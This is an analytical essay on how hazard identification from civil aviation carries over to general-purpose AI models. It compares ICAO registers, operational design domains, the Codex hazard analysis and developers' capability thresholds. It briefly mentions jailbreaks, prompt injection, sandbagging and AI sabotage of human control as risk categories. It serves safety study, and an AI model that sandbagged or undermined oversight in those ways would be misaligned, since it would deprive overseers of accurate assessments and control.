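# Identifying hazards in general-purpose AI models that have no fixed operating context

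## How aviation identifies hazards and what a general-purpose model lacks

Hazard identification is the first step in managing safety. Before an organisation estimates how likely an accident is, or decides what to do about it, it has to work out what in its activities could cause harm. Airlines, chemical plants and makers of medical devices all do this, and each starts from something it can describe, such as a specific aircraft on a specific route or a specific reactor at a specific pressure.

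The developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chat assistants and coding tools, has no such starting point. The developer releases one model, which other people then use to draft contracts, tutor children, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. Some of them modify it first. The model may also do things that its developer did not plan. Whether anyone can list the hazards of such a model in advance is an open question, and the people working on it disagree about where to begin.

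Civil aviation is a useful comparison because the industry has a written, step-by-step procedure for identifying hazards. The steps make it fairly easy to see how much the procedure depends on having an operation to describe.

### Hazards, risks and registers

The standard definitions of hazard and safety risk come from the *Safety Management Manual* (2018) of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The manual defines a hazard as a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an aircraft accident or incident, and safety risk as "the predicted probability and severity of the consequences or outcomes of a hazard". Both definitions apply to AI with one change, replacing "incident or accident" with "harm".

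People often confuse hazards with their consequences. Slush on a runway is a hazard, and one possible consequence is an overrun, in which an aircraft slides off the end of the runway. The risk is an estimate of how probable and how severe that consequence would be. Someone who lists "overrun" as a hazard has not identified what would cause it, and a safety measure usually has to act on that cause.

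ICAO also gives the example of a fifteen-knot wind, which is not necessarily a hazard. It improves an aircraft's take-off and landing performance if it blows straight down the runway, but if it blows across the runway, it can make the aircraft unstable and send it off the side. Even an analyst with complete information about the wind would need to know the runway's direction to tell whether there was a hazard.

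A hazard register is an organisation's record of the hazards it has found, usually kept as a table. For each hazard, ICAO expects a short description, a category, the possible consequences, the assessed risk, when or where the hazard applies, who identified it and on what date, and the measures against it. Many organisations also name an owner, who must make sure the measures are carried out. Staff can use the register to check whether a newly noticed hazard is already known and what the organisation did about it last time.

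### From description to register

ICAO's binding standards on safety management are in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. The latest text, in ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), becomes applicable on 26 November 2026. Under it, an airline's safety management system (the people, policies and processes by which it manages safety) must "cover a defined scope of products and services". It must also be based on a system description that identifies the airline's interfaces with other organisations, whereas a detailed description was only advice in the 2018 manual.

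An American airline must follow 14 CFR Part 5, the Federal Aviation Administration's rule on safety management systems. Section 5.51 requires the airline to apply safety risk management when it introduces a new system, revises an existing one or develops operational procedures, and when its monitoring finds a hazard or a control that does not work. Under section 5.53, the airline must analyse the system's function and purpose, its operating environment, its processes and procedures, the personnel, equipment and facilities it needs, and its interfaces. The airline must identify hazards within the context of that analysis. Section 5.55 covers assessing and controlling the risks.

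The system description therefore comes first. ICAO accepts a bulleted list or a flow chart, but expects the description to cover all of the system's external interfaces. Its sample map for an air traffic service shows the expected airlines, aerodromes and weather service. It also shows the power supplier and the building-maintenance firm, with which the air traffic service may have no formal agreement.

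Next the airline looks for hazards in the system it has described. ICAO lists eleven things to consider, starting with the system description. The others include the design of equipment and tasks, the limits of human performance, checklists, language, staffing and operating pressures, weather and lighting, and the points where organisations interact. Experienced staff talk through scenarios in workshops. Annex 19 also calls for both reactive methods, which start from past accidents and incidents, and proactive ones, which use staff reports and flight data to find warning signs.

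The airline then scores the risk. ICAO's sample scheme rates probability from 1 ("extremely improbable") to 5 ("frequent") and severity from E ("negligible") to A ("catastrophic"). If staff rate a consequence as occasional and hazardous, its index is 4B. The sample table classes 4B as intolerable, so the airline must reduce the risk or stop the activity. The two lower bands are tolerable, which may require a manager to accept the risk, and acceptable. The table never classes a catastrophic outcome as acceptable, however improbable it is.

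To reduce a risk, the airline can cancel the operation, run it less often, limit the damage, or isolate the effects and build in redundancy. ICAO notes that lowering the probability is easier and more common than lowering the severity. The airline must also check each control, because it leaves some risk and may introduce a new hazard. It records the results in the register and returns to the description if the operation changes significantly.

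### A route to a mountain airport

Take an invented airline, Larch Air, which plans winter flights to an invented airport, Tarn Valley. Its system description might run as follows.

The purpose is to carry skiers twice a day from December to March. The later flight lands at 19:40 so that passengers can leave after work. The environment is a single runway 1,500 metres above sea level, with mountains on three sides, frequent snow, shifting winds and a steep drop beyond the runway's end. The procedures include a curved approach and a fixed point after which the crew may no longer abandon the landing, because the aircraft could not climb steeply enough to clear the terrain. The people are pilots who live on the coast and have never landed at this airport. The equipment is a 70-seat turboprop with a published crosswind limit and tables of landing distances. The interfaces are with a ground-handling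 firm, a local weather observer and the airport company, whose snow crew clears and inspects the runway but leaves at 19:00, 40 minutes before the later flight lands.

A workshop with this description on the table could produce the following hazards.

| Hazard | Parts of the description that produced it |
|---|---|
| Wind across the only runway | Environment; equipment (the crosswind limit) |
| Terrain too steep to outclimb after a late decision to abandon the landing | Environment; procedures; equipment |
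| Crews with no experience of the curved approach | People; procedures |
| Pressure to land a full holiday flight when the crew ought to divert | Purpose; people |
| Loaders working beside the aircraft while another team de-ices it | Interfaces; procedures |
| Fresh snow or slush on the runway after the day's last inspection | Purpose (the 19:40 arrival); environment; interfaces (the snow crew's hours); equipment (landing distance) |

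Finding the hazard in the last row requires comparing the timetable with the airport company's staff rota. A 19:40 arrival is harmless on its own, and so is a shift that ends at 19:00. Larch Air can make the comparison because it has both documents. The full register entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Snow or slush on the runway, with no inspection since 19:00 |
| Short description | The later flight lands forty minutes after the snow crew leaves, so the pilots may rely on an old report of the runway's condition |
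| Category | Runway surface; interface with the airport company |
| When and where it applies | Tarn Valley, evening arrivals, December to March |
| Who identified it, and when | Route-planning workshop, 3 September |
| Possible consequences | At worst, an overrun down the slope beyond the runway; otherwise a diversion or a heavier workload for the crew |
| Risk before controls | Probability 3 (remote: rare cases at similar airports); severity A (catastrophic); index 3A, intolerable |
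| Controls | The airport company keeps the snow crew on until the last arrival and reports the runway's condition within 20 minutes of landing; pilots do not begin the approach without that report; they add a margin to the landing distance; the flight carries enough fuel to reach a lowland airport |
| Side effects of the controls | The extra fuel makes the aircraft heavier and lengthens its landing run, so the pilots calculate with the higher weight |
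| Risk after controls | Probability 2 (improbable); severity A; index 2A, tolerable if the responsible manager accepts it |
| Owner | Head of flight operations |

The scores are invented, and a real airline would dispute them, but each cell has an answer that someone at Larch Air could look up or get by phone.

ICAO does not claim that such a register will be complete. It acknowledges in its manual that "identification of every conceivable or theoretically possible hazard is not possible", and aviation has missed some hazards. The duty is to identify significant and reasonably foreseeable hazards. An occurrence is foreseeable if any reasonable person could have expected that kind of thing to happen "under the same circumstances". Larch Air can apply this standard because it can state its circumstances.

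### The same description for a model

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and people can build it into many different products. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a stage-by-stage review of the field, uses a definition that attributes this range of tasks to the patterns such systems learn from large amounts of data. The model itself is the trained network. A product adds instructions and an interface, and perhaps a search tool, a memory or access to the internet. The things a deployment lets a model do in this way are called affordances.

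Suppose the developer tries to fill in Larch Air's six headings before release.

The developer of a general-purpose model can describe part of its purpose. It knows which products it plans to sell, has a usage policy, and may have early customers who have shared their plans, but it cannot know what everyone else will want from the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organisations to specify why they are developing an AI system and which settings will matter, and it proposes separate profiles for sectors such as finance and healthcare. This helps once the sector is known. Ziosi and colleagues argue that the analysis for general-purpose models must also cover unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. They judge the methods for anticipating misuse to be immature and find that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

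The environment is harder to describe. A developer knows its own data centres and its own app, but it mostly cannot see whether a given answer will be used in a classroom, a law office or a hospital ward. ICAO's wind example applies here almost unchanged. A paragraph on the lethal dose of a common drug is ordinary revision material for a pharmacy student but may be dangerous for someone in a crisis. Developers also often assess a model early in its life, whereas many serious harms emerge only after other companies have integrated it into applications and deployed them at scale.

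A model developer knows how it trained and tested the model, and may have written a long specification of how the model should behave, but it does not know what procedures a customer's staff follow when they use the output. In one clinic a doctor may read every summary before it enters the patient's record, while in another the software files it unread. Larch Air treats its pilots' procedures as controls and can rely on them when it scores a risk, whereas a model developer would have to guess at its customers' procedures.

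The developer also knows less than Larch Air about the people involved. Larch Air knows its pilots' licences and how many hours each has flown. The developer knows its employees and testers, but little about the age, skill or intentions of the model's users, or about people who never use the model but are affected by its output. This comes more from the model's breadth than from its being AI. A well-being standard from the engineering body IEEE uses autonomous vehicles as an example and can name the affected groups, from pedestrians and taxi unions to parking enforcers. Ziosi and colleagues point out that with a general-purpose model, it can be unclear which effects will fall on whom.

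For equipment, the developer built the model and has the network, the training data and the training records. But it lacks a reliable description of what the model will do under given conditions, equivalent to the turboprop's landing-distance tables. It has test results, but these can shift with small changes in the wording of a prompt. Testers may also give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will. Part of the equipment does not exist yet, because customers will choose the tools.

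The remaining item is interfaces. The developer can name its cloud providers and direct customers, but can hardly name its customers' customers. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard way to list the dependencies in an AI supply chain or to say who is responsible at each interface, although some authors have proposed "bills of materials" for AI. Roles also overlap, because a company that trains an existing model further is both a user and a producer. If the developer lets anyone download the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), it may never learn where the model went.

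A model developer resembles an aircraft manufacturer more than it resembles Larch Air. Annex 19 covers companies that design and build aircraft as well as airlines, and a manufacturer does not know every route or local details such as Tarn Valley's snow crew. But the manufacturer provides limits it has tested, such as a maximum crosswind, and the airline has its own safety management duty and identifies the hazards on each route. The register entry above draws on both kinds of work, with the published landing distance as one of its inputs. A model comes with few tested limits, and many of the people who build on it have no comparable duty to identify the hazards of their particular uses.

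### Three separate difficulties

Calling general-purpose models unpredictable conflates three difficulties that have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The uses of a general-purpose model are open-ended, and would be even if the developer understood the model perfectly. A knife maker who knows the steel, edge and handle still cannot list everything people will do with the knife.

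Abilities and behaviours that nobody planned can also appear, even in a model with only one use. Suppose Larch Air licenses a model solely to answer passengers' questions about baggage. The model's skills came from training on broad data, so there is no parts list to inspect. That training will have produced some capabilities, which are things the model can do, such as finding security holes in software. It will also have produced some propensities, which are things the model tends to do, such as stating falsehoods with confidence. The baggage assistant may both be able to find security holes and tend to state falsehoods, but the falsehoods will probably affect passengers first.

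Finally, other people can alter the model or connect it to tools. Even if the developer had a complete list of uses and a complete inventory of abilities on release day, a customer could make the inventory wrong by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new data. A customer who gives the model access to a payment system changes how much harm its mistakes can do, without changing the model itself. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities, and on propensities such as sandbagging (underperforming on tests on purpose), and address affordances (such as access to tools) and the deployment context less systematically.

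Limiting the baggage assistant to baggage addresses the open-ended uses but not the unplanned behaviour. More testing before release might catch some of that behaviour, but it would not cover the refund system that Larch Air connects to the assistant a month later.

There are roughly four views on how to find hazards under these conditions. Some people would first define a specific use, including its users and setting, and look for hazards only within it, much as an airline does. Others would list the dangerous capabilities a model might have, regardless of use, because a developer can test for those before release. A third group would derive hazards from structured scenarios, each tracing a path from a source of risk through a series of events to a harm. A fourth group expects any list to have gaps and would focus on finding the missing hazards through testing and monitoring.

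## First view: define the use, then look for hazards

Someone who takes the first view would ask what a particular organisation plans to do with a model, describe that operation the way Larch Air described its flights to Tarn Valley, and look for hazards in the operation. They would not try to fill in a hazard register for the model on its own.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a humanoid robot to show why engineers need to know where a system will be used before they choose its safety controls. In a care home, the robot may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

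The argument also applies to text. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, observe that hallucination (false output presented as fact) may matter a great deal when a model summarises search results and not at all when it helps someone brainstorm a story. Context also determines how much failure is tolerable. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety targets can be as strict as one unsafe failure in a million operations, whereas in tests of language models, jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) can succeed in tens of percent of attempts. They do not conclude that the models are unacceptably dangerous, because that depends on what the failures would do in a particular use.

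On this view, a list of hazards for a model with no defined use is only a list of things that could become hazards in some setting, and nobody can score them.

### Operational design domains

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, makes the fullest case for starting from the use. She argues that general models have no defined operational envelope, which has made assessing their risk "intractable" because they have so many applications, each with its own risks. She compares this with type certification in aviation, where a regulator approves a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements. No standard procedure exists for approving a generic vehicle across all domains. She considers it unproductive to assume that evaluators must first work out how to assess a general model for every conceivable task.

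The comparison with aircraft supports Khlaaf's argument less than it seems to. A regulator can certify an aircraft design without examining every route, because the airline is responsible for that. Khlaaf's proposal gives general models something like an aircraft's tested limits, but it also requires a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

Khlaaf borrows from driverless cars the idea of an operational design domain, a statement of the conditions under which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm, and its design domain should make that clear. For AI systems in general, she proposes a taxonomy with five categories. One of her worked entries is for a skin-cancer classifier whose training data do not properly represent some groups of people.

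| Category | What the assessor considers | Skin-cancer entry |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, from a list of 17 that includes law, education and journalism | Human health |
| Users and agents | Everyone with a role, including people the data describe and people who label it | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system through which the harm arises, such as data, source code or the interface | Training data |
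| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race and others | Race |
| Assets | What the organisation must protect, such as data, computing power, staff or money | Data |

Assessors choose an application and a level of detail. They then go through every category and subcategory, including those that do not look risky, and ask what hazards might arise from their interaction. This could be very slow. Counting only the main entries, the taxonomy has eight kinds of user or agent, six vectors and seven assets, which gives 336 combinations for one application even without the 19 protected characteristics. Most of these combinations would presumably yield no hazards.

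The team then gives each hazard a hazard risk index. It works like ICAO's, except that the number stands for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and the letter for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf's template rates the skin-cancer hazard 2B (critical and probable). The team adds controls and rescores the hazard until no undesirable risk remains.

The probability letter is the weak point of the index. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood outside the scope of her paper because the designers of a machine-learning model determine how it learns but not what it learns. A design domain helps an assessor find and describe a hazard, but the probability letter, which is half of the index, is still a matter of judgement.

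Aviation regulators have also adopted the idea for machine learning. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to describe the operating conditions for the whole system (the operational domain) and for the part that contains the trained model (the operational design domain). Applicants must also show that the training data adequately cover the operational design domain. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on proposed specifications for AI trustworthiness that build on this guidance.

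Suppose Larch Air's turboprops had a camera system that recognised runways. Its design domain would specify ranges for distance, approach angle, light and visibility, and whether snow-covered runways were included. The method suits a model whose inputs engineers can describe with a modest number of measurable quantities. A language model's input can be any text, and it is much less clear what quantities would describe it.

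### Upstream, downstream and the electric motor

McDermid and colleagues call safety work "downstream" if it assesses a system in its context of use, and "upstream" if it assesses the general model, for example by testing whether it could help someone make a weapon. Most of the safety frameworks that AI developers publish are upstream.

Traditional safety engineering has a way to analyse a component before its operating context is known. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, calls such a component a "safety element out of context". The supplier doesn't know which vehicle the component will go into, so it makes assumptions about the vehicle, and the carmaker later checks whether they hold. This arrangement looks promising for a model developer, who could state assumptions about use and leave each customer to check them.

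McDermid and colleagues found this difficult in practice, even for a flat electric motor on which one of them had advised. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, fit one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with one or two motors. If a motor suddenly stopped delivering power, a car with a single axle motor would coast, while a car with separate wheel motors might pull to one side. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing an actual design, even though the motor had only one function and a handful of arrangements.

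McDermid and colleagues still suggest a way to connect the two kinds of work, though they describe it as speculative. Upstream testing could identify general ways in which models go wrong, which they call deviation classes. Downstream engineers could then work out what each class would mean in their own setting, perhaps with guideword methods from the chemical industry. One such class is distributional shift, in which a model meets conditions unlike those in its training data. Engineers working on a self-driving car might ask whether differences between French and German road signs could lead it onto an unsafe path.

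### The Codex hazard analysis

Khlaaf had already worked on applying hazard analysis to a language model. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) describe the approach they took at OpenAI to Codex, a model for writing computer code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, had reported some early findings. The analysts had a fairly definite system to describe, an interface through which users sent Codex prompts and received code.

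They began by testing what Codex could do. They acknowledge that this order may seem counter-intuitive, but a conventional risk assessment assumes that engineers know a system's capacities and limits, and nobody knew those of Codex. It did reasonably well on tasks with two or three interdependent variables and struggled with four or more. It failed at problems that required several processes to run correctly at the same time, and it could not handle specifications for a whole system, such as an aircraft.

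The team then looked for hazards from six kinds of source: applications, alignment (whether the model does what its user intends), system design, legal oversight, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They took their probability scale from a US military standard, but wrote new severity categories because they considered the usual ones too narrow for language models:

- Catastrophic (1) covers death, permanent total disability, loss of the system and irreversible environmental damage.
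- Critical (2) includes injuries, incitement or discrimination that put several people in hospital, and also consequential errors that affect many people.
- Major (3) covers injury or consequential error affecting a few people.
- Minor (4) covers errors or injuries with no long-term harm.

They published three sample entries, shown here in shortened form.

| Hazard | Index before controls | Some of the controls | Index after controls |
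|---|---|---|---|
| Codex gives people the means to build safety-critical systems, such as weapons, that once required a state's resources | 1E | Limits on the number of requests and on the generation of helper functions | 3E |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias against some groups | 2B | Usage policies, blocking of some outputs, curation of the training data | 2C |
| Codex adds further bugs when the user's own code contains bugs | 2B | Code-analysis tools, targeted training, documentation of the model's limits | 2C |

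An index of 2B means operations must stop and the problem must be fixed immediately. At 2C, senior managers decide whether to accept the risk. The move from B to C therefore matters a good deal, but Khlaaf and colleagues say it is still an open question how far each control lowers the index. The weapons entry is also odd, because the controls lower its severity from catastrophic to major but leave its probability unchanged. It is hard to see why limiting requests would make a finished weapon less deadly.

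That entry received the lowest probability because Codex could not handle complex specifications in 2022. The score therefore applied only to the model as it was then, and the analysts expected the risk to increase as the model advanced. An entry about a runway can stay accurate until the timetable or staff rota changes, but this one could go out of date with the next version of the model.

In the wider analysis, the team also identified insecure code, solutions that look correct but do not do what the user wanted, programmers who trust the model so much that they stop checking its work, unclear legal liability, and the loss of programming jobs. Users might also treat a code-completion feature as a general text generator, and the team suggested watching for outputs that contained no code. This bears directly on the first view because Codex had a declared use, and the team still had to treat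 departure from that use as a hazard.

A year later Khlaaf wrote that the framework left it unclear how to carry out such an assessment across many applications, particularly for general models. She also judged the hazard sources too broad for analysts to find hazards systematically. She intended her five-category taxonomy to solve this problem, and it does give assessors more specific things to check. But her three worked entries concern the skin-cancer classifier, the planning software of a self-driving car, and harm to a person who labels training data. None of them identifies a hazard in a general model's output to its users.

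### From a declared use to a list of risks

Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM tried to make it easier for people who are not safety specialists to identify the risks of a given use. They took five risks from an existing IBM catalogue and asked a panel of five researchers when each would be relevant. The panel produced fourteen conditions, which the team turned into three questionnaires. The project owner answers one when defining the use. Data scientists answer another when the organisation acquires a model and the third when they build the product.

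Piorkowski and colleagues give the example of a question-answering assistant in a tourist visitor centre. Members of the public will type to it and see its replies, and some may be malicious, so the answers about its use lead them to flag prompt injection (text that manipulates a model into ignoring its instructions) as a potential risk. If the model's documentation does not record whether anyone screened the training data for toxic content, they would also flag toxic output, since there is no evidence to rule it out. Reviewers then use the description of the visitor centre to decide which flagged risks matter.

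This is much quicker than working through hundreds of combinations, but the questionnaires can only select from risks already in the catalogue. They would not have revealed Larch Air's uninspected runway, which was discovered by comparing two documents that no catalogue mentions. Piorkowski and colleagues also set aside effects on jobs, communities and the environment, which they could not readily trace to a part of the system.

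The European Union wrote a similar idea into law. Under the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, whether a system counted as high-risk depended partly on its "intended purpose", a term from product-safety law. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, point out that GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose, had come out the year before. Legislators added provisions for general-purpose systems late in the process, after the release of ChatGPT. Boine and Rolnick, writing about the June 2023 draft, compare this to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

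The final Act of 2024 keeps the concept of intended purpose for high-risk systems. It defines the term as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for that purpose, and evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. General-purpose models have a separate chapter, where the heaviest duties depend mainly on a model's capabilities. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose its original provider did not intend takes on the provider's duties. The Act therefore leaves much of the search for context-specific hazards to whoever decides how the system will be used.

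### One model in a hospital and in a tutoring app

Suppose a hospital and a tutoring company license the same model. The hospital's tool reads a patient's record and drafts a discharge note, which a ward doctor checks and signs before it goes to the patient's family doctor. The tutoring company offers maths help to children aged nine to twelve, mostly on tablets at home in the evening. A workshop at each organisation might identify these hazards.

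| Use | Hazard | Source | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge notes | The tool drafts notes at noon from a medicines list that another hospital system updates only overnight | Interface between the two systems | The family doctor continues a drug that the ward stopped that morning |
| Discharge notes | Doctors have thirty fluent drafts to sign at the end of a shift and little time to read them | Staffing and procedures | Errors in the drafts reach patients |
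| Discharge notes | The model sometimes adds plausible details that are not in the record | The model | The family doctor acts on a test result that does not exist |
| Tutoring | The app rewards finished exercises, so children press the tutor for answers | Product design and users | A child falls behind while appearing to do well |
| Tutoring | Children may confide in the tutor about abuse at home, and no adult reads the conversations | Users and procedures | Nobody helps the child |
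| Tutoring | The model sometimes explains a wrong method with confidence | The model | The child learns the wrong method |

The two lists share one underlying problem, the model's tendency to state falsehoods confidently. It still needs two register entries, because the doctor can check the draft against the patient's record, while the child may have no way to check the explanation. The scores would also differ, since an invented test result could kill a patient, whereas one child's mistake in long division is minor. But if the app gave thousands of children the same wrong explanation, it might count as a consequential error affecting many people, which Khlaaf's scheme classes as critical.

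The other four hazards come from the setting, and testing the model alone would never reveal the overnight update of the medicines list. That is good evidence for the first view, although the example is invented and a longer list would have a different overlap. But the developer could have discovered the model's tendency to invent details before either customer signed a contract, and both customers would have wanted to know. Piorkowski and colleagues similarly hold that use determines which risks matter, but that risks such as hallucination stay with the model from one use to the next, so an organisation need not identify them again each time.

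An assessor needs the context to describe a hazard fully and to score it. But some causes of hazards lie in the model, and a developer can look for those without knowing how the model will be used, so the claim that hazards exist only in a context is too strong.

An analyst who defines a use may also define it too narrowly. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that many failures of complex systems come from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. They expect AI to make this worse, because abilities such as natural language embed it more deeply in people's work and lives than its designers may anticipate. They cite hazard analyses by Jatho and colleagues of a system that monitors drug prescriptions and a face-recognition system for criminal justice. Both systems had a clear use, yet the analysts found previously unrecognised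 social and organisational hazards in each.

### Uses that nobody declared

A public chat assistant is a harder case because it has no declared domain beyond conversation. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025 in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80 percent of messages. But these categories are broad, and practical guidance alone includes tutoring, health advice and instructions for household repairs.

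Tutoring and teaching made up about 10 percent of all messages, so many people were already using a general assistant for one of the two jobs in the example above. The study excluded users who gave their age as under 18, so it cannot show how many of the learners were children, which would be one of the first questions in a hazard workshop. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9 percent of messages, but users were sending around 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so that share would be about 340 million a week.

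In its *Economic Index* report of January 2026, Anthropic found a similar spread across a million conversations with its Claude assistant from November 2025. It identified more than 3,000 work tasks, and the ten most common accounted for about a quarter of the conversations. If each task needed its own assessment under Khlaaf's taxonomy, with 336 combinations per task, assessors would have to consider about a million combinations.

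A defender of the first view could reasonably answer that a developer doesn't have to assess every task. The developer could start with the fifty most common uses, or with those where a mistake would do the most harm, and then move on to others. That would be well worth doing, and the usage studies would help. But how common a use is says little about how much harm a mistake in it could do, and a developer would already need some idea of what the model could do in the rare dangerous uses to pick them out.

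### Restricting everything else

A stricter answer is that developers should not allow, or at least not support, any use that nobody has assessed. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes what this could mean for AI agents. The domain is a certified subset of all the situations an agent might be in, and the safety guarantees do not apply outside it. A situation can be outside the domain even if the agent is physically able to handle it. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy may bar it from doing so at certain hours. While the agent runs, a monitor estimates the current situation w from sensor data and calculates P(w ∉ W), the probability that w lies outside the domain W.

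A hospital robot can use sensors and a clock to check whether it is within its operating domain, but a chat assistant has mostly the user's words. A pharmacy student and someone in a crisis may type the same question about a lethal dose. The monitor could calculate the probability that a user is inside the domain, but its input lacks much of the information needed to tell.

It is also difficult to keep a model to a declared subject. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether language models given a specific job would accept questions within it and refuse others. None of the models was reliable, including the strongest, although simple additions to the prompt improved refusals substantially. Newer models may do better. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather not depend on the model at all, and would surround it with simpler guards that check its behaviour. Some of these would be conventional software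 that engineers can verify thoroughly. This could work well for the hospital, where a program could compare every drug in a draft with the current medicines list. A guard that checks whether a conversation has moved from homework to a child's safety would itself need to interpret language, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards will have to use AI.

Declaring other uses unsupported would be easy, and it would make clear who had assessed what. But it would do little to protect people who use the model in those ways anyway. An airline that operates outside its approved limits answers to a regulator, whereas someone who asks an AI homework tutor about chest pain may not know that any limit exists.

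Actually restricting a model to its assessed uses would protect more people but have greater drawbacks. If a developer somehow assessed all three of the large categories in the ChatGPT study and blocked everything else, it would turn away roughly a fifth of messages, or more than 3.5 billion a week at the 2025 volume. These would include computer programming requests and many harmless requests from people with nowhere better to take them. To enforce the limit, the developer would have to examine conversations closely enough to infer what each person was doing, which would reduce privacy. It could not enforce the limit at all on copies of a model whose weights anyone can download. These drawbacks are small for a hospital or an airline that wanted a narrow tool anyway. They mainly affect general assistants, which users value largely for their breadth.

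Restriction also does not address people who intend harm, since they will not declare their use. McDermid and colleagues emphasize context, but they also say that engineers cannot ignore dangers such as the theft of a model's weights, which could have effects well beyond any one application. The hospital's workshop has no reason to ask whether its note-drafting model could help someone break into a power company's network, and neither does the tutoring company that uses the same model.

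## Second view: list the dangerous capabilities

People who take the second view would start with the model that the hospital and the tutoring company share. If that model can break into a power company's network, so can every copy of it, whatever the customer bought it for. The developer can test for this ability before release by giving the model a practice network to attack.

This approach works only if the list of dangerous capabilities is short, and its supporters think it is. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it believes that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm. For those few, a developer can do without most of the details that the first view depends on, because a model with hundreds of millions of users will have some who want to hurt people, and a single success could be disastrous. In ICAO's wind example, an analyst had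 to know the direction of the runway, but that would be unnecessary with enough runways, because some would be bound to lie across the wind.

### From a feared harm to a safeguard

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the policies of this kind that twelve developers had published in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One common element is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer expects severe risk and says it will apply extra safeguards.

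The developer works backwards from a harm. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind begins by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause harm in those ways. It uses those capabilities to define a "critical capability level".

One of OpenAI's entries illustrates the remaining steps. The harm is a terrorist attack with a known biological or chemical agent. The ability that could lead to it is giving "novices" meaningful help in creating such an agent. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it measures the help against what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021. A model that can give this help reaches the "High" threshold.

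OpenAI tests what the model knows about five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and whether it can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They set the pass marks for the automated tests in advance. If the results are unclear, an internal safety group can request slower work, such as laboratory studies or questioning by outside experts. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to elicit its capabilities.

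When a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect its weights from theft, and it must have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. The "Critical" threshold applies to a model that could help an expert develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known pathogens, or could carry out the whole process through laboratory equipment without a human. At that level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

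OpenAI has since had to act on its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra as its first model at that level. It had begun adding controls before it was sure Astra had reached the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 7 August the company required monitoring whenever staff ran Astra with tools, and many training and testing jobs remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. A hospital's hazard register could not have triggered these measures, because no hospital was using Astra yet.

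If a model reaches none of Google DeepMind's thresholds, the company deems the risk acceptable for further development and release, reasoning that the model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to the scenarios. This reasoning depends on the quality of the tests and the list of scenarios. A path to severe harm that nobody identified has no threshold, so a model could cause harm that way and still pass.

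### What the three companies list

The table compares OpenAI's framework (version 2, April 2025), Google DeepMind's (version 3.1, April 2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026). OpenAI divides its entries into Tracked Categories, which have thresholds and required safeguards, and Research Categories, which it is still studying. Google DeepMind has a tier of "tracked capability levels" below its critical ones.

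| Danger | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked Category | Critical level, plus a tracked level for lesser harm | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Included in the same two levels | No threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked Category | Critical level | No separate threshold |
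| Automated AI research | Tracked Category | Two critical levels | One threshold, which also covers fields such as energy and robotics |
| Manipulation of people | Not listed | Critical level, marked exploratory | No threshold |
| Acting against human control | Research Categories, including sandbagging and undermining safeguards | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | Threshold for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage |

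All three companies set full thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research. They differ on all the other rows. Their models are broadly similar and their staff read each other's frameworks, so the differences must come mostly from judgement about what belongs on the list.

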